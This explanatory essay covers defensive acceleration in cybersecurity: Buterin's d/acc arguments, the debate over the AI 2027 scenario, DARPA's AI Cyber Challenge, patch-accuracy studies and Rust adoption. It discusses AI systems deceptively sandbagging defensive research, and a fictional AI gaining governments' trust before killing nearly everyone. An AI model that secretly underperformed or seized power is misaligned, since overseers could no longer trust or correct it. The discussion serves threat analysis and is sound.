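# Defensive acceleration in cybersecurity: steering AI toward cyber defense

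## The case for accelerating cyber defense, and the objections from AI safety

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a proposal to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023 as a response to pandemics, war and misinformation as well as cyberattacks. In cybersecurity, it means using AI to find and repair flaws in software, prove programs correct and replace code written in error-prone languages. Its sharpest critics come from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. Several of them like the goal but doubt that the defenses will exist in time, or that they would hold against an AI far more capable than any person.

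In May 2026, a flaw in Drupal, a program that runs websites, went through the usual sequence of discovery, fix and attack. Michael Maturi, a researcher at Google's security arm Mandiant, found that on sites with one common type of database, an outsider could reach the data without logging in and possibly run programs on the server. A *vulnerability* is a flaw like this one, which lets an attacker make software do something its owner forbids. An *exploit* is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability with no available fix is a *zero-day*. Drupal's security team rated this one "highly critical" and released a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Attacks began at once, and by May 21, according to notes from the security firm GRC, another company, Imperva, had counted over 15,000 attempts on almost 6,000 sites in 65 countries.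 The patch protected only the sites whose operators had installed it. The *patch gap* is the time between a flaw or its fix becoming known and the fix reaching the machines at risk.

AI can speed up every step of that sequence for both attackers and defenders. The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology both sides have. Buterin wants to shift this balance toward defense.

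### Why favor defense at all

Buterin set out d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism*, dated November 27, 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought direction mattered as well as speed. He also distrusted the usual remedies for dangerous AI because he thought too many of them give a small group enormous and opaque power. The "d" in d/acc can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

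Buterin first argues that where defense is easy, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed. His more unusual claim is that free and decentralized government does best where attacking is hard. Mountains shielded Switzerland and the stateless peoples of Zomia, the Asian highlands that James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. The open Eurasian steppe had no such barrier, and people there either conquered or submitted. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin wrote that where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

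A few selected landscapes are weak evidence for a general law that defense favors freedom. Castles also fit that law poorly, since they favored defense, yet the lords who owned them ruled everyone else. Buterin recognizes this problem. He writes that he wants defense as in Switzerland, not as in medieval feudalism, which is why he ties defense to decentralization. A protective technology that only a few people can own may strengthen their power over everyone else.

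Buterin also argues that defensive technology reduces the number of decisions about whom to punish. On a more secure internet, for example, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy or pressure other countries in order to chase each hacker. He thinks groups without a central authority make such decisions badly, so the job tends to drift to a central board. He saw a small instance of this problem while advising Gitcoin Grants, a program in which a community's contributions decide how much money each project receives. For its fifth round, he proposed negative contributions, which would let people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea.

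Sorting technologies this way is an older idea. Buterin credits *differential technology development*, the principle of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He traces it to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to a 2022 paper by researchers at Oxford. He adds the requirement that protection should not depend on a central authority.

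Defensive technologies are hard to separate from offensive ones because most technologies serve both purposes. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin grants that the distinction is blurred at the edges but thinks the principle of favoring defense survives. In software, though, the ambiguity affects more central cases. A program that finds a vulnerability for software maintainers will find the same one for a thief, so whether it counts as defensive depends on who runs it first and who can act on the result.

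### Cyber defense as the clear case

Buterin divides defense into four domains. Two are physical: large-scale protection, such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, and protection against disease. The other two concern information, and he separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. If someone breaks into another person's digital wallet, nobody disputes who did wrong, so protection against that is cyber defense. He calls protection against misinformation info defense, because reasonable people disagree about who is misleading whom.

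D/acc should work best in cybersecurity because people can agree on what an attack is. Defenses can then rely on fixed rules, and sometimes on mathematics, without anyone being appointed to decide what is true.

In his essay's section on cyber defense, Buterin lists trusted chips inside phones, which stay protected even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone. He praises the move of applications into the browser, which runs each one in a *sandbox* that stops it from reading arbitrary files. He also mentions hardened operating systems (GrapheneOS for phones, Qubes for desktops) and sign-in methods that rely on hardware instead of passwords. Most of the rest of the section covers blockchains and *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of some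 country without revealing which citizen. The section does not propose a program for patching software with AI.

He cites cryptocurrency as evidence that security can improve. An anonymous thief who broke into the wallets could take hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money had stayed safe for over a decade. He also argues that weak defense reduces decentralization. His example is email, where the need to fight spam has left a few large providers dominant and made it very hard for a newcomer to run an independent server.

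In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that an AI bug finder of unlimited ability, available to everyone, would favor defenders because developers could use it before attackers did. They would run it automatically on each change to their code and catch the bugs before releasing the code to the public. He thought this would quite plausibly lead to software without bugs. He admitted that this felt very far away, but added that AI can go from no ability at a task to superhuman ability within half a decade.

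The reasoning is sound for new code whose developers run the tool, but it applies less well to code already released. The Drupal flaw was in software running on live sites, and checking the next release protects none of those sites until their operators update. So even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, whoever moves faster could hold it until then.

### Three ways to drop a part of the formula

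By January 2025 Buterin had settled on a longer definition, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." He explained it by asking what happens to someone who drops one of its parts.

Some people want decentralized acceleration and do not care whether the technology defends or attacks. Their position is close to effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement for speeding up technology in general, but adds a preference for many small builders. Buterin concedes that this approach may avoid a dictatorship by one particular faction. But if attacking stays easy, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who takes power by offering protection and never gives it up. Wide distribution also does not help if the danger is that AIs as a class overpower humans.

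Others would accelerate defense under central control. Buterin objects that the center is often the source of the danger. He gives two examples from Covid, which readers may dispute. He writes that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. Central control poses a similar risk in security, because an organization that can update or inspect every computer is also a prime target for attackers.

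The remaining option keeps decentralized defense but slows technology or economic growth. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice huge benefits. He also thinks the policy is unstable, because whoever cheats most under a plausible excuse gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, notably against the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not believe it can work forever.

### Buying time with liability and a hardware pause

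Buterin found the criticism about timing most compelling. According to this criticism, people could build the defensive technologies he wanted if strong AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, comes three years after that, accelerating beneficial technology is not enough, and someone also has to slow harmful technology. Buterin's 2023 essay offered no specific way to do that, but *d/acc: one year later* proposed two.

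Buterin prefers legal liability. Earlier proposals targeted an AI's users, its developers and those who offer it as a service. Buterin likes the pressure that liability puts on users, because they decide what the AI does, but many users could never pay for a catastrophe. So he suggests also holding liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking, in the course of some catastrophically harmful action. This would give everyone whose equipment an AI might take over a reason to secure it.

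Of Buterin's proposals, this one addresses the patch gap most directly, because the person who neglects a machine would bear the cost. Its weakness is that it would apply only when an AI used the machine to do catastrophic harm, so owners would have to take precautions against a liability that no one has yet faced. Insurers might price that risk, but a small firm with an old server would probably ignore it unless an insurer or a regulator pushed it to act. Buterin also notes that liability does not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

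If liability proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause," the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. In his sketch, industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all devices or for none, so nobody could exempt a favored army or company. The scheme would not cover consumer machines.

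Buterin treats both measures as stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the time gained should be used to develop defensive technology. He says an AI could take over the world by hacking our computers, releasing an engineered plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. He proposes cyber defense to counter the hacking, and sees grounds for hope in sandboxing, secure hardware and *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. In May 2026 he argued that AI-assisted proof would become one of security's most important tools, as Inabinet (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*.

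### Armor for the sheep

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments, covers the land with factories, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replied in July 2025. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the full reply and answered it point by point, and other researchers joined the discussion.

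Buterin objects that the scenario makes attackers far stronger but leaves defenders roughly where they are today. In the scenario, people in 2029 can cure cancer and upload minds, so he doubts that their computers would still be easy to break into. He rejects the common view that security is a lost cause and that the best anyone can do is patch quickly and keep a stock of vulnerabilities as a deterrent. He agrees that in the short term, a superintelligent bug finder that only attackers had would find many bugs. But if equally strong tools for finding bugs and verifying code are openly available, he argues, developers will find the bugs first.

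He expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are complicated, and a program can do exactly what its author wrote and still do the wrong thing. He also expects companies to keep spending their gains on more features in code that nobody considers critical. But he argues that neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive, where the requirement that no attacker gets control is simple to state. Hardware would need the same treatment, with chips made so that outsiders can verify them.

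Buterin's optimism about cyber defense has little empirical support. He extrapolates from a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, using a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in security. His better argument is that if the hundred million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027*, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, cannot write code free of such flaws, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good objection to the scenario, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a world where AI is merely good.

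He therefore favored defenses that do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves." Hunting down every attacker requires a dominant power that watches everyone, and a powerful AI could take over that power's systems and use them to attack. Protections for potential victims are spread across many owners, so there is no single system to capture.

### Objections that apply to ordinary hackers

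Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, had not yet read the reply when he commented, but his objection applies to any plan of this kind. If defensive AI always keeps ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? Even after Covid, governments did not invest massively in fast defenses. The objection does not depend on superintelligence. It is a claim about how people behave, and the history of ordinary security can test whether developers and owners put protections in place before attacks come or wait.

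Nielsen suggests that defensive work may be delayed because security resembles a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and markets supply too little of such goods. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Plenty of important software has the same problem, since companies everywhere build on free components that a handful of volunteers maintain. Nielsen wrote that Buterin never specified how the market should change, and that without those specifics d/acc is largely an appeal to people's values.

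Besides liability, Buterin's 2025 answer was a scheme called deep funding. Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third that depends on both. Competing AI models extend those judgments to the whole web of dependencies, and the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers sets the payments. Money goes to visible projects and misses the obscure ones they depend on, and deep funding is meant to correct this. In January 2025 it was a new proposal with no track record.

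Kokotajlo objected to the argument for armoring the sheep rather than hunting the wolves. He wrote that society deals with murder by catching murderers because body armor for everyone is not feasible. He too would rather armor the sheep when possible, but sometimes it isn't, so he would decide case by case. The two approaches hardly conflict when the threat is human criminals, since police can arrest a gang of extortionists while hospitals patch their servers. Buterin's fear that an AI could capture the enforcement system has little force when the attackers are a few dozen people with laptops, although his worry about privacy remains.

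### Objections that apply only to superintelligence

Kokotajlo also wrote in the same comment that the most powerful AIs in the world at any given time must be *aligned*, meaning that they reliably pursue what their makers and the public would want. Weaker ones can perhaps go wrong without disaster. Secure computers do not change this in his view, because even if France's power grid withstood superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. On that view, cyber defense closes only one route to takeover. Buterin would partly agree, since his own case also requires physical security and public debate to hold up.

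The AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked where the defenses would come from. In the scenario, AIs do the inventing, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defensive technology stood in the coalition's way, these AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski added that more companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. This objection doesn't apply to ordinary crime, because a thief who uses an AI model does not thereby control the model that a software maintainer uses to check for flaws. It is serious for a superintelligence, because Buterin's argument about bug finders assumes that the bug finder is honest.

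Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought people could catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own fifty. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of bad faith, and the company could train the AI against it. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy: outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to guard against its own concentration of power, OpenAI would not be doing them, and no consensus would form that this proved bad intent. Lukas Finnveden replied that the outcome depends on how united the pressure is. A few nonprofits would achieve little, but a government together with most of civil society would achieve a good deal. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different situation,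 and Davidson accepted that a company was unlikely to make the effort. The test might work, but it is doubtful that anyone would run it, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

They also disagreed about how far defenders could lag behind without losing. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader would find a strategy they had missed or would undermine their countermeasures. He would feel better with several companies within three months of one another, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would add a longer delay than that. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because new physical infrastructure takes years to roll out and so does a takeover. His argument applies better to factories and drones than to software, since an attacker needs no new factory to exploit a flaw. A patch can spread as fast as an attack, but it protects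 only the systems where someone installs it.

The two camps come closest to agreement on the value of more time. Kokotajlo agreed that slower progress in AI would leave more time to build and deploy defenses. Buterin wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Buterin would use such a delay to make the world's machines and buildings harder to attack. In the 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo's priority was international control over the development of the most powerful AIs, which he thought could work even if attack generally beats defense.

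## Automated repair under test: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Buterin's hope that developers will fix bugs before attackers find them depends on systems that can repair code as well as search it for flaws. The largest controlled test of such systems is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Contestants built *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, such systems competed on programs written for the event, but the AI Cyber Challenge used software in real use.

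### Rules that favored repair

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system for another year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*, for which they had the organizers' database and the code of all seven systems. They include members of several competing teams and of a company that helped run the contest. The final lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credit.

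The targets were open-source projects in C and Java, among them the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modeled them on old bugs, so that a language model could not recall a published fix. Some tasks covered a whole codebase, while others covered only a recent change to it, as when a maintainer reviews a proposed contribution. Eight tasks had no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

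Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw existed. They could also earn a point for judging whether another tool's bug report was genuine, and up to seven for correctly linking the input, patch and report that belonged to one flaw. They lost points for a wrong link. Later submissions earned less, down to half the full value at the deadline. The organizers also multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost about 6% and one with 40% about 13%.

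Before accepting a patch, the organizers tested it against every triggering input that any team had found for that flaw, and against the organizers' own inputs. This is a tougher test than a team could run alone, because two inputs can reach the same flaw by different paths.

### From a crash to a patch

Every scored task came with a *harness*, a small program that feeds input to one part of the software. Most systems began with *fuzzing*, running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. They built the software with *sanitizers*, which add checks that halt the program when it makes an error such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

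Fuzzers mostly make random changes to inputs, which rarely produce a valid compressed file or a correctly encoded web address. A language model can read the code that is blocking the fuzzer and write a short script to produce suitable inputs. Models can also read the source code, pick out suspicious places and try to trigger a bug in each. The two methods help each other, since even a model's failed attempt can give the fuzzer a useful starting point.

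Once an input reliably makes the program fail, the system passes the input and the crash report to a patching agent, a language model that can search files and run tools. The agent looks for the cause and edits the code. The system then rebuilds the program, runs the triggering input again and, in six of the seven systems, runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the system sends the error message back to the agent for another attempt. One finalist, Shellphish, also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. Passing these checks is weaker evidence that the program is correct than a mathematical proof would be.

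Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built its system, Atlantis, around fuzzing and conventional program analysis. The team describes Atlantis as several independent systems, which specialists in C, Java and other areas designed differently so that one failure would not stop the rest. The team extended older tools such as *concolic execution*, which solves a program's conditions mathematically to find an input that reaches a chosen piece of code. Language models supplied starting inputs and formats for these tools, though some agents also searched for bugs on their own. Atlantis could write patches for flaws it had not triggered, but the team chose not to submit those patches.

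Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, built its system, RoboDuck, to rely mainly on language models, with fuzzing as a backup (Theori, 2025). Models read the code one function at a time or several files together, alongside a conventional analyzer whose reports were wrong about 99.9% of the time. To filter out the many false alarms, another model rated each report for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent examined at most the top fifth, at about 50 cents each. RoboDuck sent the surviving reports to its triggering and patching agents at the same time, so it could start on a repair without first needing a crash.

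This design produced three correct patches for flaws that the system had never triggered, but it also produced many rejected submissions. Theori's accuracy was 44%, compared with 91% for Team Atlanta. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind them.

### The August 2025 final

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They searched 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, taking two hours on average per patch.

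Reports of the final give two sets of percentages because the organizers first miscounted the planted flaws. On award day, the program manager, Carney, gave a total of 70 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, so the 54 flaws found and 43 patched came to 77% and 61%. The organizers later corrected the total to 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the correct figures, 86% and 68%. However, DARPA's page wrongly describes the 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that the teams patched, which was 80% (43 of 54).

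The cost figures also need careful reading. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, and Carney put the cost of each successful task at about $152. DARPA compared this with the rewards that companies pay for bug reports, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "successful task" could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a set of links. At $152 each, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successful tasks, far more than the number of flaws to find. Team Atlanta's results give a fairer figure. *PatchIsland* reports that the team's patching component repaired 31 of 43 vulnerabilities in the final. The team spent about $103,000, or roughly $3,300 per repaired flaw. That is still cheap compared with a skilled engineer's time, but it excludes the cost of building the system.

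Besides the planted flaws, the systems found real ones in well-tested software. DARPA counted 18 (6 in C and 12 in Java), and the teams patched 11, all in Java. The maintainers already knew about one of the C flaws and were fixing it at the same time. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Few of the flaws resemble the Drupal flaw. Most of the Java flaws on the later list make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash a service but does not normally give an outsider control of it.

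### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, and most of its lead came from staying online. The organizers released tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system, which came last, produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug was second at proving flaws but scored almost nothing for repair because the code that submitted its patches had a bug.

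Atlantis came close to a similar failure. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the system would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to protect the harnesses. The organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project in the test, and under this rule Atlantis would have patched nothing if they had done the same in the final. The projects in the final did not have "ossfuzz" in their names.

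To see how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried simple tools on them in the lab. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using a model from early 2025 and given an input known to trigger each flaw, correctly patched 33. The researchers conclude that a system reliably applying such basic methods would have placed in the top three.

Language models still clearly helped the systems find more flaws. The finalists triggered 22 flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23. Many lay behind compressed data, encoded text or complicated file formats. Fifteen of the 22 came from tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, which suggests that AI review is especially useful when developers add new code. This fits Buterin's picture of a bug finder that runs before each release.

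### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Two reviewers checked the laboratory patches by hand. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but 20 of them were wrong. A simpler patching agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. Some patches stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place, such as by capping the number of times a faulty loop could run. Others damaged the program, including a repair to an image library that made the colors at the edges of pictures come out wrong.

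These error rates are for the two laboratory agents. They are not comparable to the finalists' patch accuracy scores, which ranged from 23% to 100%, because the organizers also counted surplus patches as inaccurate. The 43 accepted patches may not all be correct repairs, since the contest did not measure whether a patch preserved all of a program's intended behavior.

Newer models have narrowed the problem. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws, with all 630 results reviewed by hand. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws, up from 33 for the 2025 baseline. About 20% of their passing patches were still wrong, down from 38%. The comparison probably understates the progress, because the older figure pools three runs and the newer one comes from a single run. When a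 model chose among patches from several agents, it generally matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *PatchBench*, from 213 flaws in C and C++ whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of each project and altered the surrounding code so that an agent could not reuse a remembered fix. They tried each patch on many related crashing inputs, and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. On average, agents stopped the original crash in 83% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45%, so testing only the original crash overstates their success by a factor of 1.83.

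The contest's top three systems have also fallen behind ordinary coding agents. When Shen and colleagues reran them on 2026 models, Atlantis solved 48.4% of the tasks, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 42.7% and RoboDuck 29.6%. OpenAI's general-purpose agent Codex solved 59.2% using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that all three older systems also used. Atlantis had up to four times Codex's budget. Its builders had designed it for weaker models, and some of the restrictions that helped those models now hinder newer ones. For example, one of its patching agents can change only a single function.

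Even the general agents remain unreliable on hard repairs. *SecProbe* (2026) reports that no agent fully passed more than 30% of its 353 tasks. Most patching tests also give the agent a crash to start from. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports that when agents have to do the whole job, the main obstacle is finding the flaw. This is a problem for d/acc because patching, rather than finding flaws, is the step that mostly helps defenders.

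### From the contest to real projects

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and offered another $1.4 million for integrating the technology into real infrastructure software. But in March 2026, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines in an environment that the organizers had since shut down. Trail of Bits, Theori and the team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had made standalone versions, and Shellphish had published a guide for running its system locally.

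Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform that runs on a single machine and moved Atlantis onto it. On that platform, Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects, 3 of them high-severity. These finds are better evidence of practical value than the contest results, because the contest measured the share of planted flaws found, and a system can find 86% of those while an unknown number of real flaws remain.

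The contest also removed much of the work that surrounds a repair. The organizers supplied the harnesses and did not score the five tasks that lacked one. The teams did not have to persuade maintainers to accept a patch or get users to install it. The average of 45 minutes to submit a patch therefore does not measure the rest of the patch gap.

### When the other side attacks

The AI Cyber Challenge also had no attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI defenders against AI attackers in 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders started with full administrator access to their machine, while attackers knew only their target's network address.

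Across the 46 team results, defenders patched at least one flaw 54.3% of the time and attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But many defenders damaged their own machines, for example by changing unrelated login settings. Defenders patched a flaw and kept every service running 23.9% of the time, and they did both without any attacker getting in 15.2% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

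The researchers read these results as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. Under the middle definition, the data are consistent with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The strictest definition counted only 7 of the 46 machines as fully defended, even though attackers never entered 33 of them, because a defender that patched nothing failed even if its machine stayed safe. If only break-ins count, defenders succeeded on 72% of the machines, though some of that reflects weak attackers and a short time limit.

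Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent framework they tested, and people sometimes intervened to redirect the agents. The matches still show a problem that the AI Cyber Challenge largely missed. Fixing a flaw can cause harm if it disrupts the service being defended, as when a hospital's patch takes its own records offline.

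## Formal proof and memory-safe languages as ways to remove bugs

Patching flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, and every patch still has to reach the machines that need it. The other defensive strategy is to write software in which whole classes of flaw cannot occur. Engineers can use a programming language that rules out certain mistakes, or they can prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Both methods are decades old, but proof in particular used to cost far too much for ordinary software, and AI is now lowering that cost.

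### What a memory-safe language prevents

Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes of memory for a user's name, then receives a twelve-byte name. In C, the language of most operating system code, the program will copy all twelve bytes unless the programmer added a length check. The last four bytes overwrite whatever is next to the name in memory, which might be a flag marking the user as an administrator. This mistake is called a *buffer overflow*, and attackers have long used it to take control of computers.

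*Memory-safe* languages such as Rust prevent programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. In ordinary Rust, a program checks the length of data before writing it and *panics*, or stops in a controlled way, if the data won't fit. The compiler also rejects code that would use memory after giving it up.

A program written in a memory-safe language can still go wrong. If the programmer looks up the wrong customer, that customer's name fits in the eight bytes and the program shows it to a stranger. A panic protects memory but may take a service offline. Programmers also sometimes have to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. They put that code in blocks marked "unsafe," where they must prevent overflows themselves.

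### Android's figures

Memory safety flaws made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google's Android team achieved this mainly by choosing Rust for new code, without first rewriting the old code. By 2025, Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android.

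Android then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory safety vulnerability, an overflow in an image library that they fixed before its public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to search the older code, but age is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold. The unsafe blocks also don't seem to undo the benefit. They make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, and would contain about 200 such flaws at the density of C and C++, whereas the team had found only one in all of the Rust code.

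The Linux kernel, the core of Android's operating system, shows that more vulnerabilities will be found in Rust code. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* describes a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that carries messages between Android apps and system services. Two operations in unsafe code could interfere with each other, corrupting memory and crashing the system. Android's *BACKPORT* (2026) records that Google's developers also added a missing ownership check to the same driver in February 2026.

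Vander Stoep reports that developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Harder tasks may have stayed in C++, so the language might not explain the whole difference. Still, a defense that also speeds up development gives companies a self-interested reason to adopt it, which partly answers Nielsen's point about public goods.

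### Secure by Design after the cuts

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Secure by Design, a campaign to persuade software companies to build protections into their products, as SecureWorld's *CISA Secure by Design Initiative Faces Uncertainty Amid Leadership Exits* (2025) recounts. About 300 companies signed a voluntary pledge, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the campaign, resigned in April 2025. CISA's acting director told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency still held to the principles but that its approach would "evolve."

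CISA later lost about a third of its staff in the Trump administration's first year. *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts* lists the promotion of secure software development among the efforts the agency lost to the cuts.

The government has also dropped a rule that had more force than the pledge. Federal agencies used to need certain software suppliers to sign a common form stating that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget director withdrew that requirement and let each agency set its own (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). The budget office argued that the form had distracted agencies from tailoring their requirements and had ignored insecure hardware, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*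 (2026). In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, the government likewise promised to avoid costly checklists, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted.

In October 2026, CISA published a four-year plan to protect government networks and critical infrastructure while it was still recovering from the staff cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Two weeks later, Lord and Zabierek were continuing their work outside the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). A company that ignores the pledge faces no penalty, and Buterin's proposal for legal liability would partly address this.

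### Translating old C

Choosing Rust for new code leaves a great deal of C in use. In 2024 DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to automate the translation and produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) urged the government to support DARPA's work on memory safety and formal methods.

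A translator must keep the behavior other programs rely on while removing the dangerous mistakes. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Runtime Verification to do this for the part of Linux that reads the descriptions video devices send to the computer. This code had contained two memory flaws of the same kind, sixteen years apart, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones.

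The company's engineers used language models at every step. They copied out the C code, rewrote it in safe Rust, and gave both versions the same generated inputs to see whether the outputs matched. After they fixed one mistake in the translation, the outputs matched in all 54,019 runs. They then put the second flaw back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its memory and the Rust version panicked.

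The comparison also led them to a bug in the C code that the Rust version had reproduced. When the code calculates the size of a video frame, some inputs give a result too large for the space allotted to it, so the program records a much smaller number. The bug could make the device's setup fail, but it did not let anyone corrupt memory. Another developer had reported the bug ten days earlier, and Klaus joined the work on the fix.

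This result is encouraging, but it covers only one small piece of code, and Rust makes up only about 0.2% of the Linux kernel. The 54,019 matching runs also don't rule out a difference on an untested input.

### How an untrusted AI can write a trustworthy proof

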